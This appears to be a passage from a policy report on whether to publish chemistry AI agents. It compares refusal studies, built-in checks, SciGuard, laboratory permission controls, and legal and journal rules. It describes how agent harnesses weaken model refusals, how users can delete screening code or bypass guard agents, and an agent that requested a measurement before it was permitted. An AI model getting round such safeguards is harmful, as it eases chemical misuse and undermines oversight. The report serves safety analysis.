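Safeguards can act in three layers. The base model may refuse a request. The agent's code may contain checks that stop a run. Outside the code, the company that hosts the model can watch for misuse, chemical suppliers can question an order, and a cloud laboratory can decline to run an experiment. Releasing the code affects each layer differently because different people control them.

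| Safeguard | Who controls it after release | What changes when the code is public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by a hosted model | The company that runs the model | The harness may make refusals more or less frequent |
| Refusals by an open-weight model | Whoever runs a copy | The same, and the model's maker cannot update or withdraw copies |
| Built-in checks | Whoever has a copy of the code | Users can change or delete the checks |
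| Monitoring by the model's host | The host | Nothing, unless the user switches to an open-weight model |
| Checks by chemical suppliers | Suppliers and governments | Nothing |
| Checks by cloud laboratories | The laboratory | Nothing, unless the user has other equipment |

The agent's developer controls none of these safeguards in other people's copies.

### How a harness changes a model's refusals

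A model inside an agent receives the user's request together with the harness's instructions, tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps. With this added context, a model may respond differently to a request it refuses in an ordinary chat. Lee and colleagues measured the difference in October 2026. They gave four OpenAI models, with and without a harness, 50 requests from a published safety benchmark. Every request asked how to make a compound more harmful.

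The team used five harnesses. CACTUS and ChemToolAgent, the extended version of ChemCrow, connect a model to chemistry tools. Biomni and STELLA are agents for biomedical research, and DrugAgent automates programming for drug discovery. The team sent each model every request three times in each set-up, and three AI judges assessed the answers. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in three tries when the team did not disguise them.

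| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| With STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| With CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| With ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| With Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| With DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to one of the 50 requests on its own and to 36 of them inside the DrugAgent harness. ChemToolAgent and Biomni also made it much less safe, while STELLA and CACTUS hardly changed its behaviour. No harness raised the rate of harmful answers for GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models. A difference of two percentage points in the table is a single request and means very little.

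The result for GPT-6-Luna is less reassuring than it looks. On its own, the model explicitly refused an average of 46% of the direct requests. Inside DrugAgent it refused only about 9%, although the rate of harmful answers stayed low. Most of its answers in DrugAgent were therefore neither recognisable refusals nor harmful enough to count. Some may have been incomplete or wrong, and Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain a lasting protection as models improve. (They counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miss a refusal in unusual words.)

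A more capable model from the same family might also behave differently. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of GPT-5.6 to study laboratory safety. Luna is the least capable of the three, and GPT-6-Luna may have a similar place among the GPT-6 models.

Adversarial prompts gave mixed results overall, but in the most persistent of these tests, every harness made GPT-6-Luna more likely to give a harmful answer.

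#### Usefulness and safety

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the less safe harnesses were simply the more capable ones. They gave the models 50 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 answered 62% correctly. It scored 76% with STELLA, 70% with Biomni, 68% with ChemToolAgent and 28% with DrugAgent.

STELLA improved GPT-5.2's answers to science questions without making it more willing to answer direct harmful requests, so a developer can build a useful agent without weakening the model's refusals. DrugAgent made the model far less safe but also worse at science questions, so its harmful answers may not have been very useful. However, a short exam does not measure how well an agent plans or uses tools.

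#### What the study leaves open

No chemist checked whether the answers rated harmful were correct. All three judges ran on GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models under test, and a language model can mistake a confident but wrong answer for a dangerous one. The percentages therefore measure how often a model complied and gave an answer that the judge model rated harmful, not how often someone seeking to cause harm would have received a workable answer.

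The study also could not identify which part of a harness caused the change. In an exploratory comparison, Lee and colleagues switched off either the external tools or the memory in STELLA, and the tools in Biomni. Under adversarial prompting, the modified agents were still much less safe than the models alone. This suggests that tool access does not fully explain the change in those two agents, but removing one part of a harness can also disrupt the parts that depend on it.

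#### Evidence from outside chemistry

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found similar effects with different models and subjects. They gave five open-weight models requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each once as an ordinary chat and once with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call under normal prompting, depending on the model. Adding safety reminders to the standing instructions reduced the problem in all five models but did not eliminate it. The rate fell from 25% with neutral instructions to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

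*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that making tools available was enough to reduce refusals, and that telling the model to act reduced them further. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, suggests two reasons. The original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and the model focuses on reporting those results instead of deciding whether to answer. Showing the model the original request and image again before its final response partly restored its refusals. A chemistry developer could try the same inexpensive change, though nobody has shown that it works for synthesis requests.

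Comparisons between different systems support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models and agents on hazardous questions from 12 disciplines. Deep research agents, which search and combine many sources, scored 32.3% higher on average for harmfulness than plain models. The team checked its scoring method against doctoral researchers' judgements, which makes the scores more credible than those of an unchecked AI judge. But the agents and the plain models were different systems, so the gap can't be attributed to the harness alone.

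The Coscientist team was therefore right that a model's refusals can become unreliable inside an agent. The effect is large for some combinations of model and harness and absent for others, so Lee and colleagues want developers to test the complete agent and repeat the test after changes. A harness can also add risk without adding chemical ability, because publishing one like DrugAgent gives users a ready-made set-up in which some models refuse less often, even if nobody intended this.

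### Checks inside the agent's code

A developer can also use the harness to strengthen refusals. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks in a general benchmark when they worked as plain agents. After the researchers added a safety-reasoning step and a tool the model could call to refuse, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks with no further training. They also refused 19% and 24% of the harmless ones, which would be a serious nuisance for a chemist who uses the agent every day.

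ChemCrow's checks are more mechanical. Whenever a user asks for a synthesis, the software automatically compares the molecule with lists of controlled chemicals and stops the run if it finds a match. The lists include the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and weapon precursors named by the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls. If the molecule is not on the lists, the software measures how closely its structure resembles the listed chemicals and warns the user about a close match. Another tool checks whether the compound is classed as explosive under the standard international hazard classification. A third summarises the risks to the person handling a substance and to the environment.

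Bran and colleagues present the check for controlled chemicals as a way to reduce "unintended risks", and much of ChemCrow's design suits that purpose. For example, ChemCrow prompts the user for permission before it starts a synthesis on the robot platform. This can prevent an accident if the user is careful, but it doesn't stop a user who intends harm.

#### Known and new substances

A list can contain only substances already recognised as dangerous. It works well for those because finding an exact match takes no chemical judgement. A newly designed molecule will not be on the list, however toxic it is. Most of the new compounds that MegaSyn generated in 2021 would presumably have passed an exact-match check against any list.

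Comparing structures only partly closes this gap. Molecules with similar structures can differ greatly in toxicity, and molecules with very different structures can be poisonous in the same way, so the comparison will miss some dangerous compounds and flag some harmless ones. A stricter setting catches more dangerous compounds but also raises more false alarms, and no setting eliminates both kinds of error.

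A list of known toxic substances would miss new compounds, but this gap is less alarming because new toxic compounds are harder to make than known ones. A misuser with limited skill would therefore have more reason to choose a known substance, which a list can cover. The agent would still need to recognise the substance under whatever name or notation the user gave, so even an exact comparison with the list depends on the software that identifies molecules.

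#### Users who can edit the code

A built-in check loses these strengths if the user removes it. In released code, the check runs on the user's computer, in a program the user can read and change. ChemCrow's MIT licence permits such changes. A stricter licence could forbid them, but the developer would have no practical way to prevent them without being able to see what happens to private copies.

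Losing the safety checks may matter little for an ordinary harness, because they were never a barrier to people who could build or download an agent without them. Someone who deletes ChemCrow's checks ends up with roughly what they would get by connecting the same tools to a basic public agent loop, which has no chemical checks either. With a strong model, such a loop answered chemistry questions about as well as ChemCrow.

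Losing the safety checks is much more serious when the release contains something people cannot get elsewhere, such as a model specially trained to predict toxicity. The screening included in the download would then be the only barrier to misusing the new capability, and a misuser could delete that screening. When deciding whether to publish such a model, a developer should not count a removable check as protection against deliberate misuse.

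Built-in checks are still worth including. Most users are honest and will leave them in place, and a warning about an explosive or a controlled precursor can keep these users from getting hurt or accidentally breaking the law. The same checks are much stronger on a hosted agent, where users cannot edit them.

### SciGuard and AI reviewers

A fixed list cannot account for why someone wants a chemical. For example, a substance that is dangerous to people may have a legitimate use in making insecticides. *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a more flexible safeguard called SciGuard, an agent placed between the user and the chemistry models.

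When a request arrives, a language model in SciGuard infers what the user is trying to do. Its standing instructions contain safety principles and worked examples. It can look up chemical hazards, retrieve relevant laws, consult its record of earlier requests and run tools such as toxicity predictors. It repeats this process until it has enough information to refuse or answer. SciGuard does not change the chemistry models, so it can protect a model whose inner workings are inaccessible.

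He et al. tested SciGuard with three base models on 432 harmful requests and a smaller set of adversarial prompts. AI judges scored the answers out of 5 for harmlessness, and people checked a sample of the scores.

| Base model | Harmful requests: model alone | Harmful requests: with SciGuard | Adversarial prompts: model alone | Adversarial prompts: with SciGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.89 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
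| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.98 | 5.00 | 3.60 | 4.88 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.63 | 4.91 | 2.85 | 3.43 |

The improvement was small on ordinary harmful requests, where the models already scored close to 5, and larger on the adversarial prompts. SciGuard also raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions about chemical hazards from 87.5% to 90.0%, so the extra caution did not make the model less knowledgeable. ChemCrow, running on GPT-4, scored slightly better than GPT-4 alone on the harmful requests (4.92) and clearly better on the adversarial prompts (4.88). These scores are further evidence that a harness can make a model safer as well as less safe.

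SciGuard's performance depends heavily on its base model. With Mixtral, an open-weight model, it scored lower on the adversarial prompts than GPT-4 did without a guard. All three base models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how SciGuard would perform with a model from 2026. Average scores can hide a few very harmful answers, and with chemical weapons a few might be enough to cause serious harm. He et al. acknowledge that users may mislead SciGuard about their purpose, and that it may restrict safe substances or overlook dangerous ones.

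SciGuard is a good design for a hosted agent but a weak one for a public download. He et al. write that it makes risk control feasible by preventing users from reaching certain scientific models directly. But if users can download those models, or call them through a public service, they can bypass SciGuard.

An AI reviewer can also fail because of the ordinary code around it. Zhang and colleagues' ChemTriage reviews whether a laboratory has the right materials and equipment to run a planned synthesis safely. It addresses accidents and failed experiments, so its accuracy does not measure how well it would detect misuse. The team also examined a rival design in which several AI specialists report to an AI arbiter. In one case the arbiter recommended rejecting a plan, but the program approved it because the code discarded objections that were not in the required form and treated having none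 left as approval. When the team replayed the case, the program approved the plan whatever the arbiter recommended.

In a small test, preserving the arbiter's objections reduced wrong approvals from three of six to one of six, but increased unnecessary delays from one of four to three of four. A misuse check could also contain a rule that discards objections, and its developers might not notice. This is a point in favour of publishing the code of safety checks, because outsiders can find such a rule by reading it.

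### Controls outside the code

After release, a company that hosts the base model still receives every request the agent sends to the model, while the agent's developer does not. The company can therefore investigate or close suspicious accounts. If it improves the model's refusals, the change applies to every copy of the agent that uses the model, including copies from which users have removed the built-in checks.

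However, the company cannot always tell what a user is doing. A question about a toxic compound may come from a toxicologist, and an agent divides a task into many steps that may reveal little on their own, so the company needs to consider the whole sequence. If the user switches to an open-weight model, as most harnesses allow, the company no longer sees the work. That model may still refuse dangerous requests as it was trained to, but nobody is watching for repeated attempts.

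Companies that host chemistry tools can have similar control, as IBM did until ChemCrow gained planning tools that run on the user's own computer. Developers who offer a local substitute for a hosted tool should recognise that this is a safety decision as well as a technical one.

Suppliers sell materials and cloud laboratories run experiments, so their controls apply whichever software produced the plan. A supplier can refuse to sell a precursor without knowing whether the buyer used ChemCrow, another agent or a textbook. These controls are especially important once capable agents are public, because they are the only ones that someone seeking to misuse an agent cannot avoid by changing software.

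Checks by suppliers and laboratories can't stop every dangerous plan. Someone with private equipment does not go through a cloud laboratory's screening, and the test that Alampara and colleagues cite shows that people can get around some real-world checks. The studies of refusals and built-in checks do not measure how often suppliers or laboratories would stop a dangerous plan. A developer can reasonably expect supplier and laboratory checks to reduce the risk from a release, but has no good estimate of how much.

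In *Risks of AI scientists*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend that users of autonomous scientific agents complete training and obtain a licence, much as drivers do. They also want institutions to audit usage logs, with most of the data anonymised to protect unpublished research. Hosts and universities could enforce these rules on systems they run, but if anyone can download the code, a licence requirement would depend on users choosing to comply.

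### Separating proposals from permission

A laboratory does not have to give an agent authority over its equipment just because the agent can write a good procedure. In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) argue for separating what a system can do from what it is allowed to do. The language model may propose an experiment, but other software and people decide whether to run it. The controls they list include identity checks, limits on which chemicals the system can use, a list of permitted actions, approval in stages, activity logs and an independent emergency stop.

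The main advantage of this approach is that it does not require a trustworthy model. If a harness weakens the model's refusals, the model may propose something dangerous, but the proposal must still pass controls that the model cannot change. Kumar and colleagues add that safety cannot depend solely on one generative model approving another. This is a fair objection to relying on SciGuard alone, since its language model could make the same mistakes as the model it supervises.

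*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) recommends tying permission to a particular action and setting instead of giving each agent one overall level of autonomy. An agent might run low-risk calculations without asking but need explicit approval to use scarce materials or a physical instrument. Tang and colleagues suggest that a committee of human experts could approve each request to use a critical tool. They accept that thorough checks take time, and a laboratory that runs thousands of reactions could not send every one to a committee.

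The Toronto laboratory in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* has put much of this into practice. Before an experiment begins, a researcher approves its objective, the measurement method, the samples the agent may use and the maximum number of measurements. The agent can choose and submit measurements within those limits but has no direct connection to the instrument. Software on the laboratory's server checks each request, and separate software on the computer that runs the instrument checks it again.

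In one series of experiments, the agent made 465 tool calls and the software refused or delayed 12 requests. In one of these, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled it to act. Most of the others were duplicates or arrived when the instrument was busy. The controls worked in routine use, but none of the 12 requests was an attempt to cause harm.

Nine of the 12 requests failed checks in the agent's own software, and three failed checks on the instrument's computer. In the Toronto laboratory, the institution controls both. If outsiders could edit a copy of the agent's code and connect it to the instrument, only the checks on the instrument's computer would still be reliable. Laboratories that accept instructions from public agents should therefore enforce their most important limits on their own equipment.

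The same project exposed two weaknesses. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for more measurements. The interface offered no way to amend an approved plan, so someone raised the maximum from 20 to 30 directly in the stored record. The change was harmless, but it showed that anyone who could edit the record could change the limits without approval. The checks also covered only the operation of the instrument, so they could confirm that a request used an approved method but not whether the experiment was hazardous. The Toronto team suggests adding a chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a researcher approves the limits.

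Separating the agent's proposals from permission to carry them out protects a laboratory that has adopted this separation, whatever happens to the agent's code. It offers no protection when a person carries out the agent's plan by hand, or owns a robot and sets its permissions. In those cases the remaining obstacles are the model's refusals, the difficulty of obtaining materials and the skill the work requires.

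## What laws, journals and funders require

Suppliers and cloud laboratories can stop some dangerous experiments, but they have no say in whether a developer publishes an agent's code. Lawmakers, journal editors, conference organisers and research funders might have a say. Most of them have rules about AI, weapons or code sharing, but few of these rules apply to a small university team that wants to put a chemistry agent online.

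| Rule or commitment | Force in December 2026 | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | None (revoked) | Mainly federal agencies |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding | Developers of the largest models |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Six AI companies |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Binding on member states, and on individuals through national law | Anyone who makes chemical weapons or helps someone else to |
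| EU AI Act | Binding, with exemptions for research and open-source software | Developers and users of AI in the EU |
| Journal and conference policies | Conditions of publication | Authors |
| Policy of the Center for Computer-Assisted Synthesis | Internal rule | The centre's own projects |

### US rules in December 2026

The Coscientist team made full release conditional on the development of US regulations on AI and its scientific applications. Three years later, no federal law or regulation in force appears to govern the release of scientific AI agents, so on an ordinary reading the condition has not been met.

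President Biden's executive order came closest to such a regulation when the *Nature* paper appeared. The AGORA database of AI policies lists it, under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, as defunct and as applying mainly to the government. The order is best known for requiring companies to report on any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That requirement did not restrict publication, and writing a harness involves no training, so the order would not have governed what either team did with its code.

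Congress has not passed a general law on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted the leading companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate legislation (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). On 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027 (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on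 AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

Even if one of these proposals became law, it might not cover a chemistry agent, because the proposals are aimed at companies that build advanced models, and a team that writes a harness usually doesn't build a model. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, has the same limit. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with chemical weapons, but it applies only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has to consider such a law, but someone who connects its model to a synthesis planner does not.

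Export controls can apply to software of any size, and they can make a more cautious release involve more legal work than a public one. US export regulations have long excluded software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, apart from a few categories such as some encryption programs. A developer who posts an agent's code on a public website is therefore normally exempt. A developer who sends the same code to one approved applicant abroad, under an agreement not to share it, does not get the exclusion and may have to check whether the transfer needs a licence. This extra work helps to explain why an organisation in the NTI case studies expected to pay for export-control advice.

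#### A proposal for binding rules

A federal rule for scientific AI could be narrow. *AI and biosecurity*, published by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues in August 2024, proposed that a US agency evaluate a small class of biological models before release and impose safety measures where necessary. The class would include models trained with very large amounts of both computing power and biological data, and smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that is hard to obtain. Officials would start from a presumption of openness.

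Bloomfield and colleagues think voluntary assessment is not enough because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, and no standard method of assessment exists. All three reasons apply at least as well to chemistry. The Coscientist team had to invent its own misuse test, and Gomes said he had no training in policy.

As written, the proposal would not cover Coscientist or ChemCrow, since neither is a biological model. But Bloomfield and colleagues say regulators may later need to evaluate models that can run laboratory experiments autonomously, even those not trained on biological data. An agency with that power could have reviewed Coscientist and given the team the outside decision about a particular system that, according to the *Nature* statement, it was waiting for.

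### The White House accord

The most prominent US commitment on AI safety is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control over frontier models:

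1. The company monitors each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

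The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as formalising industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The text mentions that lawmakers might eventually turn the measures into law. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices.

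No university signed the accord, and it does not cover harnesses. It could affect chemistry agents indirectly, because many run on the signatories' models and better monitoring of those models for chemical threats would extend to the agents. The accord does much less about agents that run on open-weight models, and the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek and GLM did not sign.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

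The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, long predates these agents. Article I forbids member states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. It also forbids them "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do so.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, agriculture or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The definition also covers munitions designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions. A program that plans syntheses fits none of these categories, so the Convention could apply to an agent's code only through its ban on assistance.

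That ban binds states directly and individuals through national law. Each member must make the prohibited activities a crime for people on its territory and for its own citizens abroad. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or use a chemical weapon, or to assist or induce another person "in any way" to do so. A separate US law forbids teaching or distributing instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction, a category that includes poison weapons, if the person sharing them intends them to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use them for one.

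Under laws like these, the developer's state of mind matters more than the software. Someone who sends an AI agent to a friend, knowing that the friend is planning an attack, has probably committed a crime even if the agent is ordinary. A team that publishes a general chemistry agent does not know of any particular person who will misuse it. The ChemCrow team wrote in June 2023 that there was a significant risk of misuse, but knowing about a general risk is different from knowing about a particular plan. If knowing about a general risk were enough, the publishers of many chemistry textbooks could also be prosecuted.

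However, the words "in any way" are broad, and no court appears to have decided whether publishing an AI agent can count as assistance. National laws also differ in the state of mind they require. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to apply the country's chemical weapons law to a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and door handle, because Congress had not clearly meant to cover ordinary local crimes. A prosecutor who applied the law to software with many peaceful uses would face similar doubts.

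The Convention also gives members the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for permitted purposes. A government ban on all public synthesis planners would be hard to reconcile with that right. The Convention would not have changed either team's decision, because it makes deliberately helping someone make chemical weapons a crime but leaves developers who mean no harm to decide how much risk to take.

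### The OPCW's work on AI

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Convention. After a global conference in Rabat in October 2024, its Scientific Advisory Board set up a temporary working group on AI, which began work in January 2025 (OPCW (2025)). Slides from the OPCW (2026) list "what can be done now that was not possible before" as one of the group's questions. Developers face a similar question when they assess marginal risk.

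The working group published its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March. The group found that AI is already changing areas of chemistry that matter to the Convention, including synthesis planning and toxicity prediction. The same tools could help the OPCW anticipate new chemical threats that the schedules do not list. They could also reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify a toxic chemical. The group names language models, open-source synthesis tools and automated platforms among the technologies that people could use against the Convention's aims, and notes that some would do so through ignorance or too much trust in a program's output.

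It pays particular attention to automated laboratories. These are still most common in advanced research, but commercial platforms and modular equipment are making them easier to run. If chemists can work remotely and depend less on hands-on skill, inspectors may lose some of the signs they have traditionally used to recognise weapons work. This supports the view that releasing code that controls equipment deserves more caution than releasing a planning harness.

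The group recommends that the OPCW keep monitoring AI, engage with leading academic and industrial developers of automated laboratories, run exercises on realistic cases, and look for forms of governance that prevent misuse without blocking responsible innovation. The group also wants indicators of possible AI misuse that the OPCW could share with member states. None of this requires developers to do anything before publishing code, and the OPCW has no power to license software. Its inspectors verify what states declare about chemicals and facilities.

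A team that finds a worrying capability in its agent could still tell the OPCW, or its own government's office for the Convention, before publishing. The Microsoft team similarly consulted biosecurity bodies before its *Science* paper. The OPCW plans to have more contact with developers, so this should be easier now than in 2023.

### The EU AI Act's exemptions

The European Union's AI Act is a binding general law on AI, but a published chemistry agent would mostly be exempt from it. The Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they fall into its high-risk category, involve a practice it prohibits, or are covered by its transparency rules for systems such as chatbots.

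ChemCrow, for example, has an open-source licence (MIT), and the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and policing, but not planning chemical syntheses. At most, someone who offers ChemCrow to users in the EU might have to make clear to them that they are dealing with an AI system. The research exemption would probably apply too, though the words "sole purpose" are open to dispute. A company that sells a hosted agent for routine laboratory work could not safely rely on that exemption.

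A team that restricts its code for safety may lose the Act's open-source exemption. To qualify, a licence must let people use, change and redistribute the software freely, which rules out a non-commercial licence like AlphaFold 3's or a managed-access agreement that forbids sharing. Losing the exemption makes little difference to the developer, because the Act imposes few duties on developers of chemistry agents even without it. But the exemption rewards openness whether or not the open system is dangerous.

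The Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its introductory text gives lower barriers to developing chemical weapons as an example. An open-source licence does not remove this duty. As in California, the legal responsibility lies with the maker of the base model.

The EU AI Act would not have changed either team's decision. It entered into force in August 2024, three months after the ChemCrow paper, and a team could publish a harness in the EU today without asking any regulator for permission.

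### Code rules at *Nature* and *Science*

A journal cannot forbid researchers to post code on their own website, but it can refuse to publish their paper. Because academics' careers depend on publications, the risk of rejection often influences them more than a law that seems remote.

*Nature* requires authors to state whether and how readers can get any custom code central to a paper's conclusions, and to disclose restrictions. Editors and reviewers can ask to see the code, and editors may accept restrictions they consider justified, including on safety grounds. *Science* has a stricter default. It expects authors to make available all the code readers need to understand, assess and extend the results, and warns that unreasonable restrictions may prevent publication. Its editors can also agree to exceptions, as they did when they accepted the IBBIS arrangement.

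*Nature* and *Nature Machine Intelligence* belong to the same group of journals and follow the same general policy on code, but their editors accepted different approaches to releasing it. The Coscientist team, publishing in *Nature*, withheld its full code and explained why. The ChemCrow team, publishing in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, archived a public version that did not reproduce the paper's results.

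A stricter journal could have changed the Coscientist decision. If *Nature* had required a way for later readers to get the code, the team would have had to go to another journal or build a managed-access scheme, since none existed for chemistry in December 2023. A stricter journal might have asked the ChemCrow team for a list of the missing tools with a reason for each, which would have shown whether safety or other companies' restrictions kept them out. Editors can ask for such a list without judging how dangerous a tool is.

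### The NeurIPS question on safeguards

Many AI researchers publish at conferences, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, requires authors to complete a checklist of 16 questions. In question 11, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models "that have a high risk for misuse", such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult and asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

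NeurIPS lets authors withhold their code if they provide another reasonable way to reproduce or verify their results. This can be access to a hosted model, even if only registered users can use it. Coscientist's web application might have met this standard if the team had opened it to people beyond the journal's reviewers.

Two chemistry papers from 2026 show how authors answer question 11. *MSP-LLM* (Noh, Na and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that plans the synthesis of solid inorganic materials, and marks the question as not applicable because its models only produce synthesis plans. That answer is fairly easy to accept, because the model chooses from seven general operations, such as mixing and heating, and works on materials such as oxides, which have little to do with chemical weapons. The stated reason is weaker, because a model that planned routes to nerve agents would also only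 produce synthesis plans.

Liu and colleagues answered "No" for their chemistry agent, explaining that "The paper poses no such risks." Their agent predicts the products of organic reactions, works backwards from a target to a route, and proposes altered molecules with chosen properties. It runs on a specially trained model, and release decisions matter most for components of this kind. The risk may be low, since nobody has shown that the agent helps with dangerous compounds, but Liu and colleagues give no test or argument to support their answer.

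Their other answers suggest that they filled in the form quickly, and a reviewer could notice the inconsistencies without knowing any chemistry. They promise to release the code and trained models if the conference accepts the paper, but under another question they write that the paper releases no new assets, and the abstract already links to public code.

The checklist would hardly have changed either earlier decision. The Coscientist team could have described withholding code as a safeguard, and the ChemCrow team could have cited the agent's built-in checks. Question 11 would be more useful if authors who report no risk had to explain how they reached that conclusion. For a synthesis planner, they could at least state which compounds they tested.

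### Review inside a research centre

Funders could intervene earlier than journals because they deal with a team while the work is under way. Most funders encourage sharing. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, encourages the researchers it supports to make their software widely available. One NSF-funded group, the Center for Computer-Assisted Synthesis (C-CAS), has added a step that can limit sharing. C-CAS brings together university researchers who develop AI tools for planning chemical syntheses, and its *Responsible AI Policy* applies to every project in the centre.

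Twice a year, each project must report on six questions: the intended users, the ownership of data, the benefits to society, the risks of intentional misuse, the risks of accidental misuse, and the costs, including environmental ones. Researchers must also explain how they plan to reduce the costs and both kinds of risk. The centre's director and staff read the answers and pass any concerns to a working group of faculty members. The working group can recommend stopping the work, changing its scope, or not releasing a model openly. If it thinks action is necessary, the centre's executive committee approves the measure and puts it into effect.

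Of all these rules, this review would have been the most likely to change what the two teams did. In spring 2023 it would probably have supported the Coscientist team's decision to wait. But the team would have had to answer the question about misuse again every six months. By late 2026 it would have had to defend its decision about half a dozen times, with newer models and public tools to compare against, and it would have been hard to keep answering that it was waiting for Congress.

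The review would have mattered most for ChemCrow in June 2023, when the team was publishing most of its tools while warning that someone could misuse the system fairly easily. A working group that read both statements in the same report would presumably have asked which tools caused the concern and whether the public version included them. It might still have approved the release, but the team would have had to explain its reasons in writing a year before the journal paper appeared.

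The process depends heavily on the judgment of the people in it, because the policy lets reviewers refuse open release but doesn't specify the test result, capability or level of risk at which they should. Researchers assess their own projects first. The faculty members who review them are colleagues who may want similar work of their own to go ahead, and they may know little about chemical weapons.

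## Conditions under which a developer could judge release acceptable

Reviewers like those at C-CAS need a standard for how much risk is too much. They could compare the benefit of a release with the harm it would add. People who disagree about openness often accept this approach in principle. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, describes a broad consensus that people should judge the risks of openness at the margin. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, calls for "rigorous cost-benefit analysis" instead of a rule that developers always publish model weights.

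### Comparing the benefit with the added harm

Suppose that a developer considers the effects of a release over ten years. B is the benefit to science and society, and H is the harm that serious misuse would cause. The chance of such misuse is p₁ if the developer releases the agent and p₀ if the agent stays private. Release is acceptable if

B > (p₁ − p₀) × H

Only the difference between the two chances matters, because withholding the agent cannot prevent misuse that would happen without it.

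In an invented example where B is $5 million and H is $1 billion, the largest acceptable increase in risk is B/H, or 0.5 percentage points. An agent that raised the chance of serious misuse from 1% to 1.4% would pass the test because it would add $4 million of expected harm, while one that raised it to 1.6% would add $6 million and fail.

The result depends heavily on how many people try. In the earlier invented example, an agent raised the chance that one attempt would succeed from 2 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. The overall chance over the ten years would rise by about 0.1 percentage points with five attempts and about 0.5 points, which is the limit, with 25. If easier planning also tempted 25 more people to try, the increase would be about 1.5 points, three times the limit.

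### Comparing release now with release later

A release that passes this test may still be worth postponing, because the developer cannot undo it and might learn something by waiting. Suppose that a year's delay costs b in lost benefits, and that there is a chance q that decisive evidence will show that release would cause a net loss, L. A developer who waits avoids L if the evidence is bad, and loses b if it is reassuring. Waiting is better when

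qL > (1 − q)b

In another invented example, b is $1 million, q is 10% and L is $15 million. Waiting saves an expected $1.5 million and costs an expected $900,000, so it is better by $600,000. The table adds the assumption that a safe release would be worth $5 million.

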